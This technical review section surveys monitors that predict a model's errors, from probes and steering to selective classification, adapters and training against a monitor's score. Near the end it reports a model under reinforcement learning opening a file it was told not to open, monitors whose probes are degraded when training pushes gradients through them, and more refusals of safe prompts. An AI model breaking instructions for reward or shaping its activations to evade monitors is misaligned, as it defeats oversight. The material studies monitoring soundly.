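In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve a number puzzle, keeping it to 3 million weights so that they could test many layers and positions. By the end of a solution, a probe predicted the final result with an AUROC of about 0.94. They steered the model with the probe's weights, with mean differences, and with vectors optimized to make a valid final answer more likely. In one comparison on 256 problems, the optimized vectors corrected five answers and spoiled three, while the mean difference corrected five and spoiled four. The probe's weights, applied to all 22 attention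 heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. The failure of the optimized vectors is the most informative result, because they were trained to produce correct answers rather than to predict correctness.

Steering has a much stronger effect on whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, and its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. An internal confidence signal can therefore affect whether a model abstains even if it can't produce the right answer.

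Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern when they steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that varied between samples, but only by 2 to 5 points on errors the model repeated in at least four of five samples. Steering rarely corrected an answer, even when the model had answered correctly in another sample. The consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect may therefore also be hard to turn into abstentions.

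### Interventions that helped

A corrector applied to every answer can do more harm than good. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) note that fixed steering vectors disrupt reasoning steps that were already correct. Several recent methods therefore use a monitor to decide when to intervene.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They used Llama 3.1 8B's activations late in the solution to predict when it would answer school mathematics problems wrongly, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Just before the final answer, they either inserted text that made the model continue reasoning or steered its activations away from finishing. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

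| Intervention | On every problem | Only on flagged problems |
|---|---|---|
| Start another numbered step | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Insert a sentence asking for a check | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert "Wait" and a similar sentence | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Steer the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |

The monitor flagged 90 errors and roughly 72 correct answers, about 12% of the 1,319 problems. Starting another step repaired 26 of the flagged errors, so $c$ was about 29%, and spoiled 14 of the flagged correct answers, so $d$ was about 19%. The gain depended on the monitor's precision, which was about 56%. At 30%, the same corrector would have lowered accuracy.

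A second method in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* compares each step's activations with the average for correct solutions and pushes them back toward that average when they drift too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but hardly changed on shorter ones. This is the clearest evidence that steering can sometimes improve reasoning, but it comes from one model on one type of problem, where the average correct solution may be an unusually good guide.

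Sun, Stolfo and Sachan corrected single additions by a model with 2 billion weights. Their probes could often recover the first digit of the correct sum from the activations even when the model wrote a different one. A monitor flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, and the system then asked the model to redo each flagged step, telling it that the step looked suspicious. This fixed 21 of the 178 errors and left all 22 correct steps correct.

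About half of the steps in this test were wrong, which made high precision easy to achieve. None of the 22 answers was spoiled, but with so few answers, the true probability of spoiling one could still be as high as 13%. If precision were 30%, the harm from spoiling answers at that rate would outweigh the benefit of repairing them with a probability of 12%. The result shows that a model can sometimes recover from a flagged error, but it does not yet show that the method would help a more accurate model.

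Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, let the probe set the strength of steering as well. Their method, MERA, looks for the smallest change $v$ that brings the predicted error down to a limit $\alpha$:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat p(h+v)\leq\alpha.$$

For a linear probe with $\hat p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h+b)$, the solution for a flagged input is

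$$v = -\,\frac{w^\top h + b - \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The method leaves an input unchanged if its predicted error is below the limit, and makes larger changes for higher predicted errors. Lowering the probe's score doesn't guarantee a better answer, so Hedström and colleagues also calibrate the method and have it abstain when no confident correction is possible. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes notable accuracy gains for MERA over fixed-strength steering, but adds that MERA is mainly designed for tasks with labelled answers, not open-ended text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that, for the same reduction in toxic text, MERA usually harmed the model's general ability more than the paper's own method did.

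Calibration can also limit harmful corrections outside language tasks. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a separate model rewrites the instructions given to a frozen robot-control model, and a score determines when to keep the original instruction. In simulation, the false-positive rate for harmful rewriting was 38.9% with an uncalibrated threshold and 9.3% with a conformal threshold set for a target of 10%.

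## Training the model and the monitor together

A monitor trained on a frozen base model can use only what the model already computes. Joint training removes this limit by letting the monitor's loss change the base model's weights, so it gives up the independence constraint.

### The joint objective

With $\theta$ for the base model's weights and $\varphi$ for the monitor's, joint training looks for

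$$\min_{\theta,\varphi}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_M(\theta,\varphi).$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much training can raise the task loss in order to lower the monitor's loss. At $\lambda = 0.1$, training can raise the task loss by up to 0.1 for each unit by which the monitor's loss falls. If the developers block the monitor's gradient from reaching the base model, $\lambda$ only scales the monitor's own updates, and training does not raise the task loss to help the monitor.

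A high weight $\lambda$ on the monitor's loss can favour a worse base model. Suppose one base model gets 5% of its answers wrong, with no pattern that a monitor could learn. The monitor can then do no better than give every answer a 5% chance of being wrong, for a cross-entropy of about 0.20. A second base model gets 10% of its answers wrong, but only on a recognizable group of inputs, so a monitor can predict its errors perfectly and reach a loss of zero. If the task loss is the error rate, the total losses are $0.05 + 0.20\lambda$ and $0.10$. The second model has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.25, although it makes twice as many errors.

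Gradient descent can't move directly toward this solution when the target is a right/wrong label, but it does push the base model toward it when the target is graded and gradients flow through it, as in the earlier one-weight example.

### Two arguments for joint training

The first argument for joint training is that the base model can learn features that make its errors detectable. A probe can't recover detail that the base model has discarded, but joint training can push the base model to keep it. This is a good reason not to rely on frozen features alone, but a weaker reason to train jointly, because a duplicated encoder like ConfidNet's can learn the same features without changing the base model.

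The second argument is about capacity, and duplicating the encoder does not address it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, illustrate it with an exam in which each student answers five of ten questions, each on a different topic. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice will probably do better because she spent no time on questions she was going to skip. Similarly, a base model that will abstain on a fifth of its inputs might do better on the rest if it never had to learn that fifth.

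Alice's strategy fails if the examiner later asks about the other topics. The same problem arises in a system where a reviewer sometimes overrides the alarm and uses the base model's answer.

### Learning with rejection

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), developed the theory of choosing a predictor and a rejector together. Their setting has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The predictor $h$ answers with the sign of $h(x)$, and the system abstains when the rejector's output $r(x)$ is zero or below. A wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$, so the loss is

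$$L(h,r,x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y\,h(x)\leq 0\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)>0\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\leq 0\}.$$

The cost $c$ lies between 0 and 1/2. At 1/2 or more, guessing would be at least as cheap as abstaining.

The usual alternative is to abstain when the predictor's confidence $|h(x)|$ is at most some threshold. Cortes and colleagues give a one-dimensional case where this can't work. The best predictor separates the classes at a point $\theta$, but the unreliable inputs all lie far to the left of $\theta$. The predictor is most confident on these inputs, so any threshold that rejects them also rejects the reliable inputs between them and $\theta$.

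A monitor trained on the input $x$ after the model has been trained could also learn to reject that region. The case therefore shows that a separate rejector can beat a confidence threshold, but it doesn't show that the model and the rejector have to be trained together.

A hypothetical example with three groups of inputs at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line shows both effects. The predictor can draw only one boundary and must assign a single class to each side.

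| Position | Share of inputs | True class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | always + |
| 2 | 40% | always − |
| 3 | 40% | + in 80% of cases, − in 20% |

Predicting the majority class in every group would take two boundaries. The predictor with the fewest errors outputs −, −, + for groups 1, 2 and 3, and is wrong on 28% of inputs (all of group 1 and a fifth of group 3). Suppose the loss for abstaining is 0.1.

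| Design | What it rejects | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor, threshold on its confidence | Everything | 0.10 |
| Best predictor, rejector trained afterwards | Groups 1 and 3 | 0.06 |
| Predictor and rejector chosen together | Group 3 | 0.04 |

No confidence threshold on this predictor does better than rejecting everything, because group 1 is always the last to be rejected. A rejector trained afterwards can reject groups 1 and 3, and the system then answers 40% of inputs without errors. The joint solution follows Alice's strategy and uses a different predictor, which answers +, −, −. On its own this predictor is worse, with 32% errors, but all its errors are in group 3, which the system rejects. The system then answers 60% of inputs without errors.

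#### When two-stage training loses nothing

The joint solution wins here because the predictor can draw only one boundary. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that the class is $+1$. If the predictor can learn $\eta$ exactly, the best answer at each input is the more probable class, whatever happens at other inputs. Abstaining is cheaper when the chance of error is at least $c$, that is, when

$$\max\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\} \leq 1-c.$$

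When the optimal monitor is a threshold on the predictor's own confidence, two-stage training and the softmax baseline can both do as well as joint training. Franc and Prusa's *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* reaches a similar conclusion for systems that must keep their selective risk below a limit. Developers can construct the optimal selective classifier directly if they know the class probabilities or can estimate them well.

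Joint training may help even modern networks, which can represent functions much more complicated than a single boundary, because they learn from limited data and their probabilities are often far from the true ones. Experiments are needed to determine how much it helps a real network.

#### Training the pair

The rejection loss jumps between fixed values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cortes and colleagues replace it with a convex upper bound:

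$$L_{\text{MH}} = \max\Bigl(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(r(x)-y\,h(x)\bigr),\; c\Bigl(1-\tfrac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Bigr),\; 0\Bigr).$$

They prove that, without restrictions on $h$ and $r$, minimizing this bound leads to the same decisions as minimizing the original loss.

The formula shows how a rejected example stops affecting the predictor. Take $c = 0.25$ and an example on the predictor's boundary, so $y\,h(x) = 0$. If $r(x) = 1$, the first term is 1.5 and the second is −0.25, so the first is larger and its gradient improves the predictor on this example. If $r(x) = -1$, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.75. The second is larger and doesn't contain $h$, so the predictor learns nothing from the example.

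Cortes and colleagues tested this on seven small data sets against an established method that puts a threshold on the predictor's confidence. At $c = 0.25$, the joint method had a lower rejection loss on six, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On a data set for detecting skin in images, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. When they made the older method reject the same share of that data as the joint method did, it got 13.5% of the accepted cases wrong, compared with 3.0% for the joint method.

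The experiments don't include a rejector trained afterwards on a fixed predictor, so, as in the three-group example, part of the gain may come from having a separate rejector rather than from training the two together.

### SelectiveNet

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) sort the later theory into three formulations. One keeps the predictor, the rejector and the cost $c$. Another adds a rejection label to the classes. The third fixes the coverage and minimizes the error rate among accepted answers, and SelectiveNet is its best-known neural version.

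SelectiveNet has one shared body and three heads, which are small output networks:

- the prediction head $f$ names the class;
- the selection head $g$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means that the system should accept the answer;
- the auxiliary head also predicts the class, and the developers discard it after training.

The selection head is the monitor, with $1-g$ as its alarm score. For $m$ training images with task losses $\ell_i$ and a target coverage $\kappa$, the first two heads train on

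$$L_{(f,g)} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;\kappa-\hat\phi\bigr)^2, \qquad \hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g(x_i).$$

The first term is the average loss over the accepted images. The second is a penalty for accepting too few, with $\lambda = 32$.

For example, suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1. Accepting all of them gives an average loss of 0.6. Rejecting the last one lowers the average to 0.1 and the coverage to 75%. With a target of 80%, the penalty is 0.08, so rejecting the image reduces the total from 0.6 to 0.18. With a target of 95%, the penalty is 1.28, so rejecting it increases the total to 1.38.

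The selection head never receives an error label. Its training signal comes from the derivative of the first term, which I write here with $\hat r$ for the average loss over accepted images:

$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial g(x_i)} = \frac{\ell_i-\hat r}{\sum_j g(x_j)}.$$

Training therefore raises $g$ for images whose loss is below the current average and lowers it for the others, while the coverage penalty raises $g$ for all images when too few pass. $g$ also weights each image's influence on the prediction head, so an image with $g = 0.01$ has a hundredth of the influence of one with $g = 1$.

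Early in training, before the body has learned useful features, the network might select an arbitrary subset of images and overfit to it. The auxiliary head prevents this by training on all the images with an ordinary loss, which makes up half of the total loss. This also means that the rejected images still help train the shared body.

#### Results

Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage level, then adjusted the threshold on unlabelled images to hit that level. Their baseline was the maximum class probability of a standard network. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the two methods made roughly the following numbers of errors among the accepted answers.

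| Coverage | Error rate, softmax | Error rate, SelectiveNet | Errors, softmax | Errors, SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 432 | 395 |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 260 | 219 |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 84 | 69 |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 29 | 22 |

SelectiveNet also did better at telling cats from dogs. At recognizing house numbers, it matched softmax at 95% coverage and beat it at lower coverage. A small test on predicting the strength of concrete had no softmax score to use, because the output is a number. SelectiveNet's squared error at 80% coverage was 30.5, compared with 35.5 for a method that runs the network 200 times with dropout and measures how much the outputs vary.

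If the capacity argument is right, a network trained for a given coverage should have the lowest error rate at that coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this by adjusting each network to the other coverage levels, with mixed results. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for the one trained for 90%. But at 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had the lowest error rate of all the networks, 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for the one trained for 80%.

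Geifman and El-Yaniv also plotted the body's activations in two dimensions. The standard network separated the classes fairly well even among rejected images, while SelectiveNet mixed up rejected airplanes, ships and birds. They suggest that SelectiveNet saves capacity by not separating images it will reject. If so, its answers on those images are less useful than a standard network's would be.

### Paying to abstain

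Other joint methods let the network lower its loss on hard images at a price. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe one that adds an abstention class to the softmax. With $p_y$ for the probability of the true class, $p_a$ for the probability of abstaining and a fixed number $o > 1$, the loss is

$$-\ln\bigl(p_y + p_a/o\bigr).$$

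Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.3. If another 0.6 goes to wrong classes, the loss is 1.20. If that 0.6 goes to the abstention class and $o = 2$, the loss is 0.51. Probability on the true class counts twice as much as probability on the abstention class, so abstaining lowers the loss only when the network can't identify the class.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used hints. A second output $q$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the true label the training code mixes into the prediction:

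$$p' = q\,p + (1-q)\,y, \qquad L = -\ln p'_y - \lambda \ln q.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a true-class probability of 0.2, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.86, whereas with a true-class probability of 0.9, the same change raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.40. The network therefore learns to output a low $q$ for images it finds hard, so $q$ can be used as a confidence score. DeVries and Taylor applied this score mainly to unfamiliar inputs, so their results provide less evidence about errors on familiar ones.

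### A better classifier or a better selector?

SelectiveNet's advantage over softmax could come from a selection head that is better at finding errors or from joint training that produces a better classifier. The original comparison does not separate these explanations, because the softmax scores came from a different network.

Feng and colleagues (2023) separated them by training SelectiveNet as usual, then ignoring its selection head and ranking the answers by the maximum class probability from its prediction head. They did the same with a method that uses an abstention class. Results improved across the data sets and coverage levels they tested, with no extra computation, which suggests that the learned selectors were not the source of the gains. Pugnana and colleagues include this approach in their benchmark.

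Feng and colleagues concluded that the joint methods' gains come from a classifier that generalizes better, and that the classifier's own scores are the better way to select. They also found that the methods improved further with an entropy term in the training loss that discourages spread-out probabilities.

Given this result, developers who haven't trained the base model yet can use SelectiveNet's joint loss to train a better classifier, then drop the selection head, freeze the classifier, and choose a monitor by the usual two-stage tests. If the base model is already trained, the result gives them little reason to change it.

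Training the model and the monitor together doesn't guarantee a better classifier. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods, including SelectiveNet, abstention classes, ConfidNet, ensembles and plain softmax, on 44 data sets of images and tables. Earlier studies had used at most seven methods and ten data sets. No method was best overall, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

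### Adapters on a language model

Few developers can retrain a large language model from scratch to suit a monitor. Joint training with adapters takes less compute, and Obeso and colleagues have measured most carefully how much this helps, using hallucination monitors. One version of their monitor is a linear probe on the frozen model, and the other adds trained adapters to all the layers before the probe.

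The labels came from another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for every name, date and citation in the base model's texts. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In another test, with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Both versions of the monitor were trained on these labels and tested against labels of the same kind, so labelling errors probably lower both scores.

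An annotated phrase is often longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore used a loss that starts by scoring every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each phrase:

$$L_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\bigr).$$

BCE is the cross-entropy for a right/wrong label, $i$ and $s$ index tokens and phrases, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Tokens inside a phrase have a weight $w_i$ of 10 because most tokens are not in a phrase.

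On long texts by Llama-3.3-70B, adapters raised the share of invented items caught at a 10% false-alarm rate from 65% to 72%. On competition mathematics, which was not in the training data, they raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.864 to 0.875, but lowered the share of errors caught at the same false-alarm rate from 69% to 65%.

#### What the adapters do to the answers

Obeso and colleagues compared two penalties for keeping the adapted model close to the original: the ordinary next-word loss, and the KL divergence of the adapted word probabilities $\pi_\theta$ from the original ones $\pi_0$, averaged over the tokens of a text:

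$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_0(v)}.$$

$\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, so a small $\lambda$ gives more weight to the monitor's loss. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the monitor's loss counts 99 times as much as the penalty, and at 0.5 they count equally.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1, another language model, preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's, so 50% means no difference in quality.

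| Monitor | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-word penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-word penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
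| Adapters, KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The adapters clearly damage the model when they are trained without a penalty or with the next-word penalty at 0.01, the default setting behind most of the paper's adapter results. With the KL penalty at 0.5, the damage disappears and the monitor keeps about 90% of its gain over the linear probe. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty.

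Suppressing large changes in the model's behaviour reduced the monitor's advantage very little, which suggests that the monitor doesn't need those changes to find errors. The gain probably comes more from the extra trainable weights than from the freedom to change the model's answers.

A model with a small KL divergence from the original can still give different answers. Suppose the original model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each. A divergence of 0.105 would shift them to about 0.72 and 0.28, and a divergence of 0.0046, the exact figure for the best setting, would shift them to about 0.55 and 0.45. The second shift is slight, but it can occur at every token. Over 500 tokens the divergences add up to about 2.3, so many full answers will differ from the original's somewhere, even if they are just as good on average.

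Obeso and colleagues also saw changes in content, with some adapted models expressing uncertainty more often. One gave a referee's name but added that it could not confirm it. The evidence is a handful of examples, all from monitors that read the last layer and had only a weak penalty. This caution might be welcome, but it also makes the error labels out of date, because they describe text that the original model wrote.

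The AUROCs above also come from those original texts, so they measure how well an adapted network detects errors in the *unadapted* model's writing. Detection should therefore be about as good if the adapted copy only reads finished answers in a second pass, as described earlier, which leaves the answers unchanged. In the cross-model tests, adapted monitors also worked on other models' texts, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's texts.

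Neither version is ready to run unattended. In a test on short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever an adapted monitor with the KL penalty gave a score above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 28% to 50%, but it answered only 19% of questions, down from 76%. The monitor withheld more than half of the correct answers, which fell from about 21% of all questions to about 10%.

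### Teaching the model to judge itself

A language model can also report its confidence in its own output. Kadavath and colleagues popularized this approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked Anthropic's models whether a proposed answer was true, and used the probability the models assigned to "true" as a score. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they knew the answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated on them.

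If joint training updates the weights that produce the answers, the labels may become outdated. They record which questions the model could answer before training, and that set may change slightly during training.

In a more recent version, Obeso and colleagues asked Llama models whether a given sentence in their own reply contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts. Training adapters to give the correct "yes" or "no" improved this only marginally. The base model's activations evidently contain more information about these errors than its answers do, although a different prompt or training set might have made the answers more accurate.

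### Self-monitoring agents

The monitors described so far all produce a score for use outside the base model. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, asked whether a monitor helps the network it monitors. The base model was an agent, with a few tens of thousands of weights, that learned by trial and error to find food and avoid predators in a one-dimensional world. Three added modules estimated its confidence and surprise, predicted its internal state five steps ahead, and adjusted how far ahead it planned.

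In the add-on design, two of the modules trained on their own losses, and the gradients from those losses also reached the agent's shared layers. The agent received the modules' outputs as extra inputs. In the integrated design, the agent's behaviour depended directly on those outputs. For example, low confidence made the agent explore more, and the predicted internal state went directly into the part that chose its actions.

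The table shows the food eaten per death after 50,000 steps in a changing environment, averaged over 20 runs.

| Agent | Food per death |
|---|---|
| No modules | 1.03 |
| Add-on modules | 0.90 |
| Integrated modules | 1.08 |
| Add-on modules trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| No modules, slightly larger network | 1.18 |

Xie concludes that self-monitoring works better when decisions depend on it. The difference between 1.08 and 0.90 is fairly large but not quite significant ($p = 0.06$). The integrated agent was not significantly better than one without modules ($p = 0.67$), and a larger network without modules had the highest average. Xie acknowledges that integration may only have undone some harm from the add-on modules, and that the extra inputs to the decision layer may explain the rest of the difference.

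The study provides little evidence about error detection. The confidence output was not trained to predict mistakes, since the module's only loss concerned changes in the agent's internal state. In the add-on design, the output stayed close to one value, which is unsurprising without error labels. Xie considers it a failure that the agent ignored its monitor, but the independence constraint requires the base model to ignore a monitor that alerts a reviewer. A control run with the modules' gradients blocked would have shown whether those gradients caused the add-on agent's lower score.

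Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Where Cognition Lives*. Their networks, with 4 to 6 million weights, solved puzzles about reordering five objects and could vary the computation they spent on each. A label marked 15% of the puzzles as worth eight times as much as the others. When the researchers connected this value to the network's stopping mechanism and trained everything together, the network did not learn to use it. The correlation between a puzzle's value and the computation spent on it was −0.01.

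They then froze the networks and let a separate rule choose the number of steps $n$ for each puzzle:

$$n^* = \arg\max_n\;\hat s\,\hat p(\text{success}\mid n) - \lambda n.$$

Here $\hat s$ is the puzzle's estimated value, $\hat p$ is a trained estimate of the chance of success, much like a monitor's score, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each step. This rule raised the payoff to 0.698, from 0.546 for a rule that considered only difficulty, on a scale where 1 means solving everything.

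The value of a puzzle had nothing to do with its content, so the task gave the network no reason to keep that information. Joint training might do better where value and content are related. Both studies used tiny networks, and they don't support a general rule that a monitor has to be part of the network's decisions. A frozen model with a separate component that acts on the score can also work.

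### Comparing the designs

For a finished base model, a linear probe is the natural first choice. If the probe misses too many errors, the next step is a duplicated encoder or an adapted copy of the model run in a second pass. Joint training makes most sense when the base model has not been trained yet, and developers should compare the jointly trained model with a standard network of the same size that uses softmax scores. In the table, "adapter" means an adapter that stays active while the base model answers.

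| Design | Detection quality | Effect on the base model | Cost | Removing the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage probe | Limited to the frozen features; AUROC 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B on long texts | None | Lowest; training can use stored activations | Answers stay the same |
| Detached, trained alongside | Same limit, and the monitor has to follow a changing model | None, if the code blocks every route | One combined training run | Answers stay the same |
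| Duplicated encoder | Can learn its own features; this added 0.01 to 0.02 to ConfidNet's AUPR-Error in two tests | None | Extra memory and a second pass through the copied layers | Answers stay the same |
| Adapter | AUROC 0.89 in the same test as the probe | Changes answers; serious harm without a penalty, little average loss of quality with a strong KL penalty | Training through the whole model, but no second pass | Original answers return |
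| Fully joint | Mixed; softmax scores from the jointly trained classifier beat SelectiveNet's learned selector | Changes all the weights, for better or worse | Highest; requires training the base model | The head comes off, but its effect on the weights remains |

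## Using the monitor's score to train the model

Joint training lowers the monitor's loss, so the monitor better predicts the base model's errors. Developers can instead train the base model to get lower alarm scores, which makes the monitor's score a training objective as well as a measurement.

The two kinds of training push the score of a wrong answer in opposite directions. Suppose a wrong answer has an alarm score of 0.9. In joint training, the monitor's loss compares this score with the error label, so training pushes the score up towards 1. If the score is the penalty, training pushes it down towards 0 without using an error label. Both kinds of training push the score of a right answer down.

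Training the base model on the monitor's score changes its weights and answers, and breaks the requirement that the monitor's verdicts not be used as rewards. Developers may accept this because they want a model that makes fewer errors and can't afford to label enough of its answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimated that 300 training steps would cost about $344,000 if a large language model with web search graded the answers. Grading them with probes cost about $3,800.

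A lower average score may mean that the model makes fewer errors or that the monitor has become worse at detecting them. To tell which, developers have to measure the model's behaviour in some other way and test the monitor again on labelled answers.

### Two gradient terms

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of such a penalty into two terms. In a simplified version with one score per answer, the base model gives answer $a$ to input $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$, and the monitor reads the model's activations and outputs the alarm score $s_\theta(x,a)$. Training lowers the average score

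$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[s_\theta(x,a)\bigr].$$

The weights $\theta$ affect this average both through the answers and through the activations, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[s_\theta(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{which answers the model gives}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\,s_\theta(x,a)\bigr]}_{\text{the score of a given answer}}.$$

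The first term makes answers with high scores less likely. It uses the score only as a number, like a reward in reinforcement learning, so no gradient has to pass through the monitor. The second term changes the activations that the monitor reads while leaving the answer as it is.

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with a monitor score of 0.8 half the time and a right answer with a score of 0.2 the other half. The table shows the effect of each term on its own.

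| | Probability of the wrong answer | Score of the wrong answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After a step on the first term | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| After a step on the second term | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Both steps lower the average score by the same amount, but only the first reduces the error rate. In a real network, the two effects are harder to separate because the same weights produce the activations and the answers. A step on the second term will usually change some answers too, perhaps for the better.

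Detaching the score with a stop-gradient removes the second term and keeps the first. The first term still changes the weights, so the same answer will have somewhat different activations after each update, and a probe fitted before training may become less accurate.

Developers can avoid this problem during training by running the answers through a frozen copy of the original model and scoring the copy's activations. Those activations never change for a given text, so the text always gets the same score, and the second term is zero. The copy takes extra memory and has to process every answer. Using it also solves the problem only for the scores used in training. If developers later want to monitor the trained model through its own activations, they still have to check whether the old probe works on those activations.

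### Harmfulness and a forbidden file

Fel and colleagues measured how much each choice affects the monitor. Their probes detected harmful text and rule-breaking, not errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about error monitors.

In the first experiment, a language model with 9 billion weights had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, but the model was instructed not to open it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of runs in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When Fel and colleagues subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file.

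The model behaved similarly whether or not gradients passed through the score, but the original probe lost much more accuracy when they did. With gradients, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, in 150 updates. Without them, it was still 0.87 to 0.90. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. These figures are averages over three runs.

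The second experiment trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B that others had modified to stop refusing requests. Here the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks harmful answers above safe ones. When gradients passed through the original probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, but a newly fitted probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the original probe's score served only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

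Fel and colleagues also isolated the second gradient term. They started with a training loss computed on a frozen copy, then added a penalty whose gradient passed through the trained model's own activations. Without the penalty, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.84 for Llama. With it, the values were 0.67 and 0.74.

The next table compares the best version of each model under two methods. A separate language model rated the answers' harmfulness from 0 to 1. The safe prompts resemble harmful ones but deserve an answer. Fel and colleagues did not use the second set of safe prompts to choose the best versions.

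| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered, second set | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradient through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradient through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
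| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The reward from the frozen copy almost eliminates harmful answers and largely preserves the original probe, but the model refuses more safe prompts. Fel and colleagues required every chosen version to answer at least 80% of the first set of safe prompts. Mistral barely met this minimum and answered 67% of the second set.

Freezing the copy may matter less than blocking the gradient. When Fel and colleagues computed the reward from the current model instead of the frozen copy, without passing gradients through the score, the original probe's AUROC was again 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama.

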